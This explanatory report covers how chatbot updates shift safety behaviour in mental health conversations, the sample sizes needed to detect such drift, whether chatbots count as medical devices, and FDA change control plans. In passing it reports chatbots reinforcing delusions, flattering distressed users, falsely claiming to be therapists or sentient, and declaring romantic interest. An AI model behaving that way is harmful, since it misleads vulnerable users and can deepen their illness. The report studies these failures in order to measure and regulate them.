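Researchers have known since 2023 that a model can change a great deal while its name stays the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 (cited in Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026, *Test Before You Deploy*). Those versions are now old, and whether code runs is weak evidence of how a chatbot treats someone in distress.

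*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in conversations much closer to mental health use, starting from 14 opening messages. Five of these come from a user who seems manic or psychotic. In one, the user has slept two hours and believes that lifts are stopping at whichever floor comes to mind. Another AI model then played the user for 20 turns. Graders scored the chatbot's harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions or flattering the user, and its helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

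The researchers tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's developer interface in early October 2025. They compared the results with those from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark that had tested the same model name on the same 14 messages in mid-August. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but by October helpful behaviour was ahead by a similar margin.

The August results came from the original benchmark, but a difference in test setup is unlikely to explain the reversal, because GPT-4o scored about the same in both months. The timing of the change roughly fits the retraining that OpenAI announced later in October. Although the change was an improvement, anyone who relied on the August results in October would have been badly wrong about the model.

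Results can also depend on whether a test uses the finished product or the developer interface. Kirgis and colleagues tested a model name that OpenAI describes as pointing to the version of GPT-5 currently in ChatGPT, and OpenAI offers a similar name for GPT-4o. Yet GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the developer interface. The prompts, filters or other software around the model may account for the gap. Tests of mental health chatbots should therefore use the finished product, even though such tests are harder to automate.

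### Telling drift from noise

A swing from ten to one in one direction to about ten to one in the other is hard to explain by chance. Most updates will probably cause smaller changes, and to detect those a company needs to know how much its test results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan designed the disposition drift instrument to measure this variation. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests. The instrument has 30 questions for each of the main dispositions, with six wordings of every question.

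In the null test, each version of a model answers every question twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so any gap must be noise. Kaplan ran this test on the self-interest questions in 40 set-ups. The two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points, with almost no tendency for one round to score higher than the other. The gap looked statistically significant in two of the 40 set-ups, the number expected from chance alone.

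Kaplan also reports the smallest change the instrument would detect 80% of the time. For self-interest, this was about 3 points when the model nearly always gave an acceptable answer, and between 6.5 and 11 points when its answers varied more. For harmful requests, where the test had only 35 questions, it was between 11 and 23 points. The AI grader caused 2% to 16% of the noise on self-interest, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. Adding questions would therefore help more than improving the grader, but halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

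Small differences between test runs can look like drift. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* identified three changes in chatbot services within 30 days, all of which left little or no trace in the interface. But the extra variation between consecutive days probably came from the test, which listed the items in a new order each day.

An overall score can also hide a change. In an early trial of Kaplan's method across seven tendencies, harmful training lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18. A mental health chatbot would need separate scores for suicide, psychosis and eating disorders.

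Kaplan tested two small models and caused the drift deliberately, so it is unclear how well the instrument would work on a company's own updates or on conversations about distress. The instrument is also too coarse to detect changes in rare failures, such as an increase from 1% to 2% in the share of a chatbot's replies to crisis messages that are unsafe.

### How many conversations does a test need?

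Suppose a company wants to detect that doubling. It runs a number of separate test conversations with each version and has a grader mark each one as safe or unsafe. The standard formula for the number of conversations per version, n, is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The old and new rates of unsafe replies are p₁ and p₂, here 0.01 and 0.02. The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm. It is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, in which an unchanged chatbot would appear to have changed 5% of the time. The value of z₂ sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of this size. It is 0.84 for 80% power. Putting in the numbers gives:

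n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

With 2,300 conversations per version, the company would expect about 23 unsafe replies from the old chatbot and 46 from the new one. The number needed rises steeply as failures become rarer or the change gets smaller:

| Change in the rate of unsafe replies | Conversations needed per version |
| --- | --- |
| 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
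| 1% to 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

At 80% power, the company would still miss a real doubling one time in five. That may be too often if the test is an acceptance criterion for releasing an update. Raising the power to 90% increases the number of conversations needed from 2,300 to about 3,100. Sending the same messages to both versions and comparing the replies in pairs can reduce this number, because some messages are riskier than others.

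#### Long conversations

The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent, but verdicts on replies from the same conversation are not, because a chatbot that has begun to encourage a delusion will probably continue. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of replies per conversation and r is the correlation between them. With 20 replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the company would need about 6,700 replies instead of 2,300. Kaplan found design effects of up to 3 just from asking the same question in different words.

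Starting many conversations from the same message causes a similar problem. Running each of the 14 opening messages from Kirgis and colleagues 165 times would produce 2,310 conversations but cover only 14 situations.

Long conversations also make it harder to compare the old and new versions fairly. The simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes, so after a few turns the two versions are having different conversations. If the new version calms the user early, it may never receive the dangerous messages that the old one had to handle.

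An average over a whole conversation can hide differences in timing. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less and less after that, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often towards the end. GPT-5's pattern is probably safer for someone who becomes more unwell during the conversation.

Even 20 turns may be too few. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. This may be because safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, or because such messages keep people talking.

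#### Model graders

Reading 4,600 conversations takes a long time, so companies will usually have an AI model grade most of them. When unsafe replies are rare, even a fairly accurate grader can flag more safe replies than unsafe ones. Kaplan's grader recognised 77% of answers known to contain harmful medical advice. Suppose a grader does equally well on crisis replies but also wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. If 1% of the old version's replies were unsafe, nearly three-quarters of those it flagged would be safe. If the new version's true rate were 2%, the flagged share would rise only from 2.75% to 3.5%, and the company would need about 8,400 conversations per version to detect the change.

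Human ratings aren't a firm standard for checking the grader either. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade every conversation and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 on whether the chatbot had suggested outside help, but only 0.20 on sycophancy and 0.13 on harmful advice. More training for the assistants and clearer definitions would probably help, as the researchers acknowledge.

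Kaplan argues that a grader's biases matter less when the aim is to detect change, because they cancel out if the same grader scores both versions. The biases cancel out only if the grader makes the same mistakes about both. If retraining makes a chatbot warmer, its bad advice may sound kinder and the grader may miss more of it, so the score could improve while the advice gets worse. To check for this, the company could have clinicians grade a random sample of replies from each version without knowing which version wrote them, then compare the AI grader's error rates on the two samples.

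## Which mental health chatbots are medical devices?

A company that measures how an update changed its chatbot doesn't have to show the FDA the results unless the chatbot is a medical device. In the United States, whether a chatbot is a device depends mainly on its intended use, so only one of two apps might be a device even if both run on the same model and give identical replies to someone with depression.

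### The US test

Software can be a device under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing a disease or other condition, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. An article is also a device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body, unless it is meant to do so mainly through chemical action or metabolism.

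The Act excludes software functions that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to diseases or conditions. Without this exclusion, the part of the device definition about bodily functions, taken literally, might cover an app that helps people relax. The exclusion applies to functions rather than whole products, so one app could contain a sleep diary that isn't a device and an insomnia treatment that is.

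Intended use means the maker's objective intent, which may differ from what the maker claims to intend. A regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, covers how to prove it. The current text, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), allows several kinds of evidence:

- the maker's labels, advertising and other statements, written or spoken
- the design of the product
- the circumstances in which the maker distributes it
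- the maker's knowledge that people use it for a purpose the maker doesn't advertise

Intended use can also change after a product goes on sale.

The FDA's explanation of the rule, in the Federal Register (2021), cites several cases in which sellers avoided or denied any medical claim. One seller labelled cocaine substitutes as incense and "not for drug use", but a court still found that they were drugs. Others sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert. The court reasoned that the lack of labels might strengthen the evidence, because buyers could tell from the setting what the gas was for. A product's name can also be evidence, and the FDA gives "CardioCalm" as an example.

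So a notice that a chatbot is no substitute for therapy wouldn't protect a maker who promised relief from depression in its adverts. Implied claims can also count. When the FDA proposed the rule in 2020, it quoted a court's view that a claim to treat disease counts even if the seller makes it "with a wink and a nudge".

Claims matter most when a product has no medical effect of its own. In one case, honey counted as a drug because the seller claimed that it cured various diseases. A chatbot falls somewhere between honey and laughing gas, which does have a medical effect of its own. Talking to a chatbot could plausibly help or harm someone with depression, but most conversation isn't treatment.

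### Low-risk products that the FDA leaves alone

Some software meets the definition of a device but poses so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules, a policy called enforcement discretion. The FDA briefing for its advisers gives two mental health examples. One is software that offers patients with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day", a behavioural technique they can use when they feel more anxious. The other is software that gives people recovering from addiction educational information, reminders or motivational guidance.

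Both are for people with a disorder, so the healthy-lifestyle exclusion probably doesn't cover them. The FDA leaves them unregulated only because it considers them low risk, and it could change this policy without a new law. It isn't clear that the policy would cover a chatbot that made up its own skill of the day and so might suggest skipping meals to someone with an eating disorder.

FDA has a separate policy for low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. Its current guidance on the policy, *General Wellness* (2026), replaced a 2019 version on 6 January. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that the guidance allows two kinds of claim. A maker can claim that its product supports general health, for example by helping with stress, sleep or self-esteem, without mentioning any disease. It can also claim that its product helps people reduce the risk of certain chronic diseases, or manage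 those diseases, through a healthy lifestyle.

A product that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder does not qualify as a general wellness product, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a regulatory tracker published by the app maker Veisund. The FDA's January revision of its general wellness framework gave makers more leeway, particularly for wearables and other sensors. The revision did not change the formal definition of a wellness product, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026).

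Moen also notes that the guidance doesn't mention AI. This leaves makers to judge whether a chatbot is low risk. A fixed breathing exercise is almost certainly low risk. A generative chatbot that makes the same modest claims seems harder to defend as low risk, because it might encourage a delusion or mishandle a suicidal user.

### Where four products fall

| Product | Is it a medical device? | How sure is the answer? |
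| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescription chatbot for depression | Yes | Almost certain |
| App that "supports your mood" | Probably not one that the FDA would regulate | Fairly sure for a mood diary, less sure for a generative chatbot |
| Companion app | Probably not | Fairly sure, if the maker makes no health claims |
| General assistant whose maker knows that people confide in it | The FDA doesn't treat it as one | Sure about current practice, much less sure about the law |

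The prescription chatbot is easy to classify as a medical device because its maker offers it as a treatment for a named disease, depression. In the FDA's hypothetical example, the maker later wants to sell it without a prescription to people who feel sad but have no diagnosis. The agency presented this as a change to a medical device, so removing "depression" from the label wouldn't necessarily take the product outside device law.

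A device can also be in use before the FDA authorises it. A pilot programme called TEMPO lets companies collect real-world data without the usual premarket authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

"Supports your mood" resembles the claims about stress and self-esteem that the wellness guidance allows. The app could count as a medical device if the maker advertised it as a remedy for depression, or designed the conversations as a course of treatment for depression but avoided the word. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that a product's functions, as well as its claims, can bring it under FDA oversight. Companies have a strong incentive to keep their products unregulated. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on such products, told MedTech Dive that most generative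 AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

A companion app such as Replika offers company, and loneliness isn't a disease, but the chatbot's replies could be used as evidence that the app is a medical device. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher, told the FDA's advisers in 2025 that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. If a companion app told users that it was treating their anxiety disorder, the FDA might argue that treatment was its intended use, especially if the maker knew about the replies and did nothing. It is unclear whether a court would treat a chatbot's reply as a statement by its maker.

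General assistants are the hardest to classify. MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as currently outside the FDA's purview. But the regulation lists a maker's knowledge of unadvertised uses as evidence of intended use, and the makers of these assistants know well that people use them for mental health support.

### Does knowing about therapy use make an assistant a device?

OpenAI publishes estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning each week, so it plainly knows that people in serious distress confide in its product. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. One way to get it would be to argue that they are already medical devices:

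1. The maker knows that many people use its assistant as therapy.
2. Some of these people are using it to treat a disease, such as depression.
3. A maker's knowledge of how people use a product is evidence of its intended use.
4. For this assistant, the evidence is strong enough to prove that the maker intends it as a treatment.
5. Neither the healthy-lifestyle exclusion nor enforcement discretion applies.

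If all of this is true, the assistant is a device that the FDA should regulate, at least when people use it as therapy.

It is easy to show that the maker knows people use its chatbot for mental health. Besides OpenAI's own figures, Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models reported using one for mental health. It is harder to say how much of this use is treatment. Many people who want emotional support are lonely or stressed rather than ill, and the Act's wording on treatment covers only disease; "other conditions" appears only in the part about diagnosis. Still, among hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, some surely have depression and use the chatbot instead of a therapist.

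The text of the regulation supports using knowledge as evidence. So does a House of Representatives report on the 1976 device amendments, which says the government may consider how a product is used when deciding whether it is a device. The FDA seems unlikely to exercise enforcement discretion, because it reserves that for low-risk functions and talking to a suicidal person isn't low-risk.

That leaves the question of whether a maker's knowledge is enough to prove intent.

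#### What the regulation allows

The regulation limits what the FDA can infer from a maker's knowledge of how its product is used. If the FDA has cleared an app for insomnia and the maker learns that doctors are also prescribing it for depression, the FDA can't conclude from this alone that the maker intends the app for depression. But a footnote in the Federal Register restricts this protection to products already legally on sale for at least one medical use. ChatGPT isn't one of these, so OpenAI doesn't have the protection that the insomnia app's maker has.

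The FDA decides intended use case by case, from all the relevant evidence, so OpenAI's knowledge isn't necessarily enough to establish it, even though OpenAI lacks protection. The same footnote mentions that Congress or the FDA could make rules for particular products under which knowledge alone would be enough for some violations. Such rules would hardly be needed if knowledge alone were always enough.

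The court cases are also a poor match for ChatGPT. In one, a manufacturer argued that it didn't intend its surgeons' gloves for medical procedures, but its only customer bought them solely for medical use. The people buying laughing gas at the concert presumably all wanted it to get high. By contrast, only about one in five US adults who use chatbots turn to them for emotional support, and most of those people probably use them for other things too.

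The Supreme Court has not settled how far the FDA can look beyond a maker's claims to establish a product's intended use. In a 2000 tobacco case, four dissenting justices rejected the idea that only promotional claims can prove intended use, and the majority declined to decide the point. Lower courts have often sided with the FDA, but a large AI company would have good reason to appeal the issue to the Supreme Court.

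#### What about books and search engines?

There is a good objection to classifying a chatbot as a medical device solely because its maker knows that people use it for their mental health. By the same reasoning, a bookshop that sells self-help books about depression would be selling medical devices, and Google would need authorisation because it knows that people search for their symptoms.

The objection is weaker if the evidence also includes design. A book gives every reader the same text, whereas a chatbot can ask a person questions, tailor its replies to the answers and remember them for months. Through training, its maker also influences how it responds when someone wants to stop taking their medication. A maker that built in weekly therapy sessions and symptom tracking would be in a very different position from a bookshop.

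US law often treats similar objects differently according to their purpose. The Federal Register quotes a legal scholar's examples: a glass pipe is illegal drug paraphernalia only if someone intends it for drugs, and a car would come under the aviation regulator only if someone intended it to fly. Similarly, an ordinary search engine isn't a medical device, but one built and sold to diagnose depression might be.

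Some design evidence shouldn't count, however. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 to respond more safely to people in crisis, and if this made ChatGPT a medical device, other companies would have a reason to avoid similar work. When a drug firm gives doctors extra safety warnings about an unapproved use, the FDA sensibly doesn't treat the warnings as evidence that the firm intends that use. The same reasoning should apply to crisis safeguards in chatbots.

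Overall, knowledge alone probably doesn't make a general assistant a medical device. Knowledge combined with features built for therapy might.

An update could therefore change a product's legal status. Suppose retraining causes an assistant to start assessing users for depression and planning their treatment. The company's advertising would stay the same, but the way the product works would change, and the way people use it probably would too. If the change was accidental, intent would be hard to prove at first, but easier once the company had noticed the behaviour and decided to keep it.

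Even then, the FDA would struggle to separate the device from the rest of the product. The agency regulates software by function, but an assistant uses the same model for therapy and for spreadsheets, and a user can move from one to the other in the same conversation.

### The UK and the EU

British and EU law also start from the maker's intended purpose. Under guidance published by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in 2025, a digital mental health product is a medical device if it has a medical purpose, such as treating or monitoring a mental health condition, and its software does enough to qualify. An app that only displays a self-help leaflet about depression would probably not be covered, but a chatbot that adapts a course of therapy to each user probably would. This approach resolves the objection about books, but the rules still wouldn't cover a general assistant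 if its maker claimed no medical purpose.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 ties intended purpose closely to the maker's materials, such as the label, instructions and advertising. It has no direct equivalent of the US wording on a maker's knowledge of unadvertised uses. Its introductory text excludes general-purpose software from the definition of a device, even when it is used in a healthcare setting, along with software for lifestyle and wellbeing. ChatGPT is therefore more clearly outside device law in the EU than in the US.

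The EU's Rule 11 sets the risk class of software that qualifies as a medical device. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, which requires review by an independent body. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A maker whose chatbot informed decisions about suicidal patients would have trouble arguing that it belongs in class IIa.

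### What the FDA has authorised so far

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries by 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), up from more than 1,200 when the agency briefed its advisers in November 2025. Moen checked the list later in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device for any purpose.

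In November 2025 the FDA said that none of its AI devices were for mental health, which was probably too broad. Moen (2026) points out in *can a chatbot diagnose you?* that the FDA's list of AI devices includes six aids for diagnosing autism. The FDA counts such aids among digital mental health devices in its own briefing. Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, was more careful when she told the advisers that none of the authorised devices involved generative AI for mental health conditions.

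In July 2026 the FDA cleared another digital therapeutic, Motivista, for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, which include social withdrawal and loss of motivation. Motivista isn't a conversational AI either.

Clearer rules may take a while. The FDA received 116 public comments about the November 2025 meeting of its advisers, and clinicians' groups asked it to define terms such as "therapy" and "digital mental health medical device", according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Paranoid Android*. The FDA plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments but hasn't set a publication date. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI leaves open which software functions are devices.

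## How does a predetermined change control plan work?

Before each change to software that counts as a medical device, its maker has to work out whether the change needs the FDA's permission or only has to be recorded. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is useful only for changes that need permission.

### When a change needs a new submission

Most AI devices have reached the US market through a route called 510(k), which compares a new device with a similar one already on sale. After clearance, the maker must file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. For high-risk devices with premarket approval, any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even slightly, generally needs a supplement to the original application, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined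 Change Control Plan* (2024).

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA listed three kinds of software change that may need a new 510(k):

- a change that creates or alters a risk of significant harm
- a change to a safeguard that prevents significant harm
- a change that significantly affects what the device does clinically or how well it performs

The maker usually only has to record other changes in its quality system, the procedures and files it must keep for designing and producing its devices. For example, a company that sells an authorised app for depression would probably just record a change to the colour of a button. It would probably need a new submission if it loosened the filter that catches suicidal messages, because that filter is a safeguard against serious harm.

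The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes this system as evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely the same. In practice, devices change often. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024, makers had filed 53,315 supplements for 1,678 devices with premarket approval, or about 32 per device. Most of those devices don't use AI.

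### The 2022 law and the guidance

The FDA proposed change control plans for AI in the 2019 paper. Congress gave them a basis in law on 29 December 2022, when the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a maker doesn't need a new 510(k) or a supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements for each change, instructions for using the device safely as it changes, and a duty to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended.

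The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023, finalised it in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The summary in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan and six example devices. Regulators elsewhere have developed similar schemes.

The guidance consists of recommendations, so a maker can propose a different kind of plan if it meets the law's requirements. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker doesn't have to use it, but must follow it if it does. If the maker makes a listed change without following the agreed method, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek to seize it or get a court order against its sale.

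Before authorising a plan, the FDA has to be satisfied that the device would stay safe and effective after every change on the list. If the maker can't fix problems with the plan, the agency may authorise the device without it. To add a change to an authorised plan later, the maker generally needs a new submission.

A company seeking a 510(k) may compare its device with one that has a plan, but it must use the version from before any changes under that plan. It can use the updated version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission. This presumably stops updates that the agency hasn't examined from becoming the standard for competitors.

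### What goes into a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the maker intends to make and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. "Improve the model" would be too vague. "Retrain the model on new data from the same type of sensor to reduce false alarms" is much closer to what the FDA recommends, though the maker would also have to give the performance it expects and how often it plans to update the model.

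The FDA suggests three types of change that may be suitable:

- improving measured performance by retraining on new data from the same kind of patient and input
- accepting new sources of input, such as another make of camera that meets a set specification
- adapting the device to a subgroup of its existing patients, once the maker has enough data on them

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will carry out and check each change. It covers four areas.

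The maker describes how it will collect new data that represent the patients who will use the device, and how it will decide the right answer for each case, for instance by having several clinicians read the same scan. It has to keep the test data away from the people and software doing the training, because a model can score well on cases it has already seen and do badly on new ones. Test data should generally come from different hospitals or clinics than the training data.

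**Retraining.** The maker identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as collecting a certain number of new cases or detecting a change in the incoming data.

**Evaluation.** The maker sets out the tests, the statistics and the acceptance criteria (the results a changed device must reach before release). It should compare the new version with both the original device and the most recent one. It also has to check things it didn't mean to change, since retraining to catch more cases of a disease can produce more false alarms. The FDA doesn't set a single pass mark for all devices, so the maker has to propose and justify its own. The guidance also doesn't set validation thresholds for language models that act as graders, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out, and this gap matters more for a chatbot than for a heart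 monitor.

**Updates.** The maker explains how it will install the new version, tell users about it and watch for problems afterwards. The FDA also asks whether the maker has criteria for going back to the previous version if something goes wrong.

In the third part of the plan, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk that the device becomes less accurate for some groups of patients. The maker also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them. Updates that are harmless on their own could cause problems together, as OpenAI believes happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

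#### When a test fails

If a changed device misses its acceptance criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and not release the change. The maker may test again if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA added this exception in the final guidance. The exception is sensible if, say, a server crashed halfway through the test, but a maker could be tempted to apply it too broadly.

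Repeated testing is risky even when the maker is honest. Suppose a company retrains its model ten times, none of the versions is good enough, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will avoid gradually learning what is in the test. Using new cases for each attempt would be safer but more expensive.

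#### What users learn

The FDA recommends that the device's labelling, which includes its instructions, tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. It should also say that updates may change how well the device works, what data it needs or how to use it. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the evidence for it and the device's current performance. It shouldn't describe planned changes that the maker hasn't made yet, because users might think they are already in place.

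The maker should also publish a summary of the planned changes, the tests and the results needed for release, but it can leave out trade secrets. The FDA asks whether users can refuse an update or read about it before installing it, but it doesn't recommend that every device offer these options.

### Automatic and local updates

An update is manual if a person reviews the retrained model or takes some other step before release, and automatic if software makes the change by itself. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests limiting how far the software can change the device. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing medical AI after release, notes that AI devices on the market are generally locked, so they don't keep learning from patients.

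An update can be global, where every user gets the same version, or local, where the device changes differently for a particular hospital or patient. The FDA's hypothetical example of a local update is software that recommends ventilator settings. The maker retrains it for patients with a particular disorder, checks the results against patient outcomes and harmful events, and installs the new model only at the hospitals where it applies.

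Local updates can make a device more accurate for the people who use it, but they are harder to monitor. If 50 hospitals each had their own version, a fault in one might affect too few patients to stand out in the overall figures. The plan therefore has to explain which local conditions justify a separate version, and the labelling should cover changes made at particular sites.

### Why the intended use has to stay the same

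Section 515C requires a device to stay within its intended use after any change made under a plan. The FDA adds that changes should generally also stay within the indications for use, which specify the condition and patients the device is for. The agency believes it would be hard to judge in advance whether a device would still be safe and effective for a new purpose.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program helps primary care clinicians assess skin lesions from photographs, and its plan lets the maker add new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker can test whether the program works equally well with the new cameras. The maker can't use the same plan to release a version for patients, even if the model is identical. A clinician can examine the skin and overrule the program, whereas a patient might see a reassuring result and not go to a doctor. Testing the program's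 accuracy on photographs wouldn't measure that risk.

The final guidance allows some exceptions for changes to a device's indications, such as specifying that the device can work with an additional component. The FDA encourages makers to discuss such changes with the agency before applying.

### An intensive care alarm, from proposal to release

The FDA also gives the example of a hypothetical intensive care alarm. The software analyses signals such as a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, because staff who hear too many may start to ignore the real ones.

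The plan sets two acceptance criteria. The false-alarm rate must fall by a statistically significant amount. Sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the alarm catches, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's sensitivity. The second criterion matters because a device could meet the first by never sounding an alarm.

The FDA uses letters for the thresholds, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the original device catches 90% of real episodes and the margin is 5 percentage points, so the new version has to catch more than 85%. The FDA authorises the device with this plan, and the maker starts selling it. Later, the maker collects new recordings, has clinicians mark the episodes of instability, sets some recordings aside for testing, and retrains the model on the rest.

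In the test, the new model catches 445 of 500 real episodes, or 89%. Another 500 episodes might have given a slightly different figure, so the maker calculates a 95% confidence interval:

0.89 ± 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.89 ± 0.027

The true sensitivity is therefore plausibly between 86.3% and 91.7%. The bottom of this range is above 85%, so the model passes. If the maker had tested only 100 episodes and again found 89%, the range would have started at about 83% and the model would have failed. This calculation treats the original device's 90% as exact, but a real analysis would also allow for its uncertainty.

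The maker then runs both models on recordings from 2,000 stable patients. The old model gives a false alarm for 200 of them and the new one for 150, a fall from 10% to 7.5%. Treating the two sets of results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. This interval doesn't include zero, so the new model meets this criterion too.

The maker can now release the new model without another submission. It updates the labelling with the new performance figures, tells hospitals about the change and records the evidence in its quality system. If the test had shown a sensitivity of 83%, the maker would have had to keep the old model in use, no matter how much false alarms had fallen.

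Comparing each new version with the original device prevents a slow decline. Suppose the maker compared each version only with the one before it, and each update lost 3 points of sensitivity. Every update would be within the 5-point margin, but after four updates sensitivity would have fallen from 90% to 78%. The second update would fail a comparison with the original because its sensitivity, at 84%, would be 6 points lower.

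In another version of the example, the maker retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this, but the plan covered only detection and included no tests of predictions. The maker therefore needs to make a new submission, even though the model still detects instability as well as before. The example leaves open whether the maker could release the model without mentioning the new ability.

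*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real example, Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker retrained the program under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The update had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the program correctly rules out. No patient could appear in both the training and test data. The maker also had to check that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

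### How many devices have plans?

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 they found, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

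Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 and found plans for 28 of them, or 16.7%. Carvalho and colleagues report that 53 devices of all kinds had plans by the end of that year, and only 15 of these were AI devices. The researchers may have used different lists of AI devices or different rules for what counts as a plan. In all three counts, most devices have no plan.

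Radiology accounted for 15 of the 28 plans in the 2024 sample, neurology for four and anaesthesiology for three. This partly reflects where AI devices are most common. Another reason may be that radiology programs usually have a fairly narrow task, such as finding a particular abnormality on a scan, which makes changes easier to specify and test.

Less information is available on what the plans allow. IntuitionLabs' *FDA PCCP Explained* cites an analysis by Brendan O'Leary, a consultant who used to run the FDA's digital health centre. The authorised plans he found covered retraining models to improve diagnosis, adjusting the thresholds at which an algorithm gives a result, and adding genetic variants to a test. These substantial changes would previously have needed new submissions, but none gives the device a new purpose.

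It is unclear why so few makers have plans. Lawyers quoted by Eglovitch (2025) in *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* say that preparing one takes a lot of work. A maker has to design tests for changes it may never make, so a company that updates its device every few years may find it easier to file a new submission each time. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience had got plans authorised, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They conclude that there are barriers nobody has identified yet.

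### Criticisms and replies

#### The scope is too narrow

King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) argues that the guidance is a poor fit for devices that learn continuously, because the maker has to go through the full design process for each change, including testing the entire device. A maker could hardly do this for a device that adjusted itself every night without automating the tests. The law firm also warns that a company could spend heavily on such a device and then fail to reach agreement with the FDA.

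Baumhardt has a more practical complaint about the Special 510(k), a shorter FDA application for some changes that a company makes to its own device. A maker can use it to revise an existing plan but not to add a first one.

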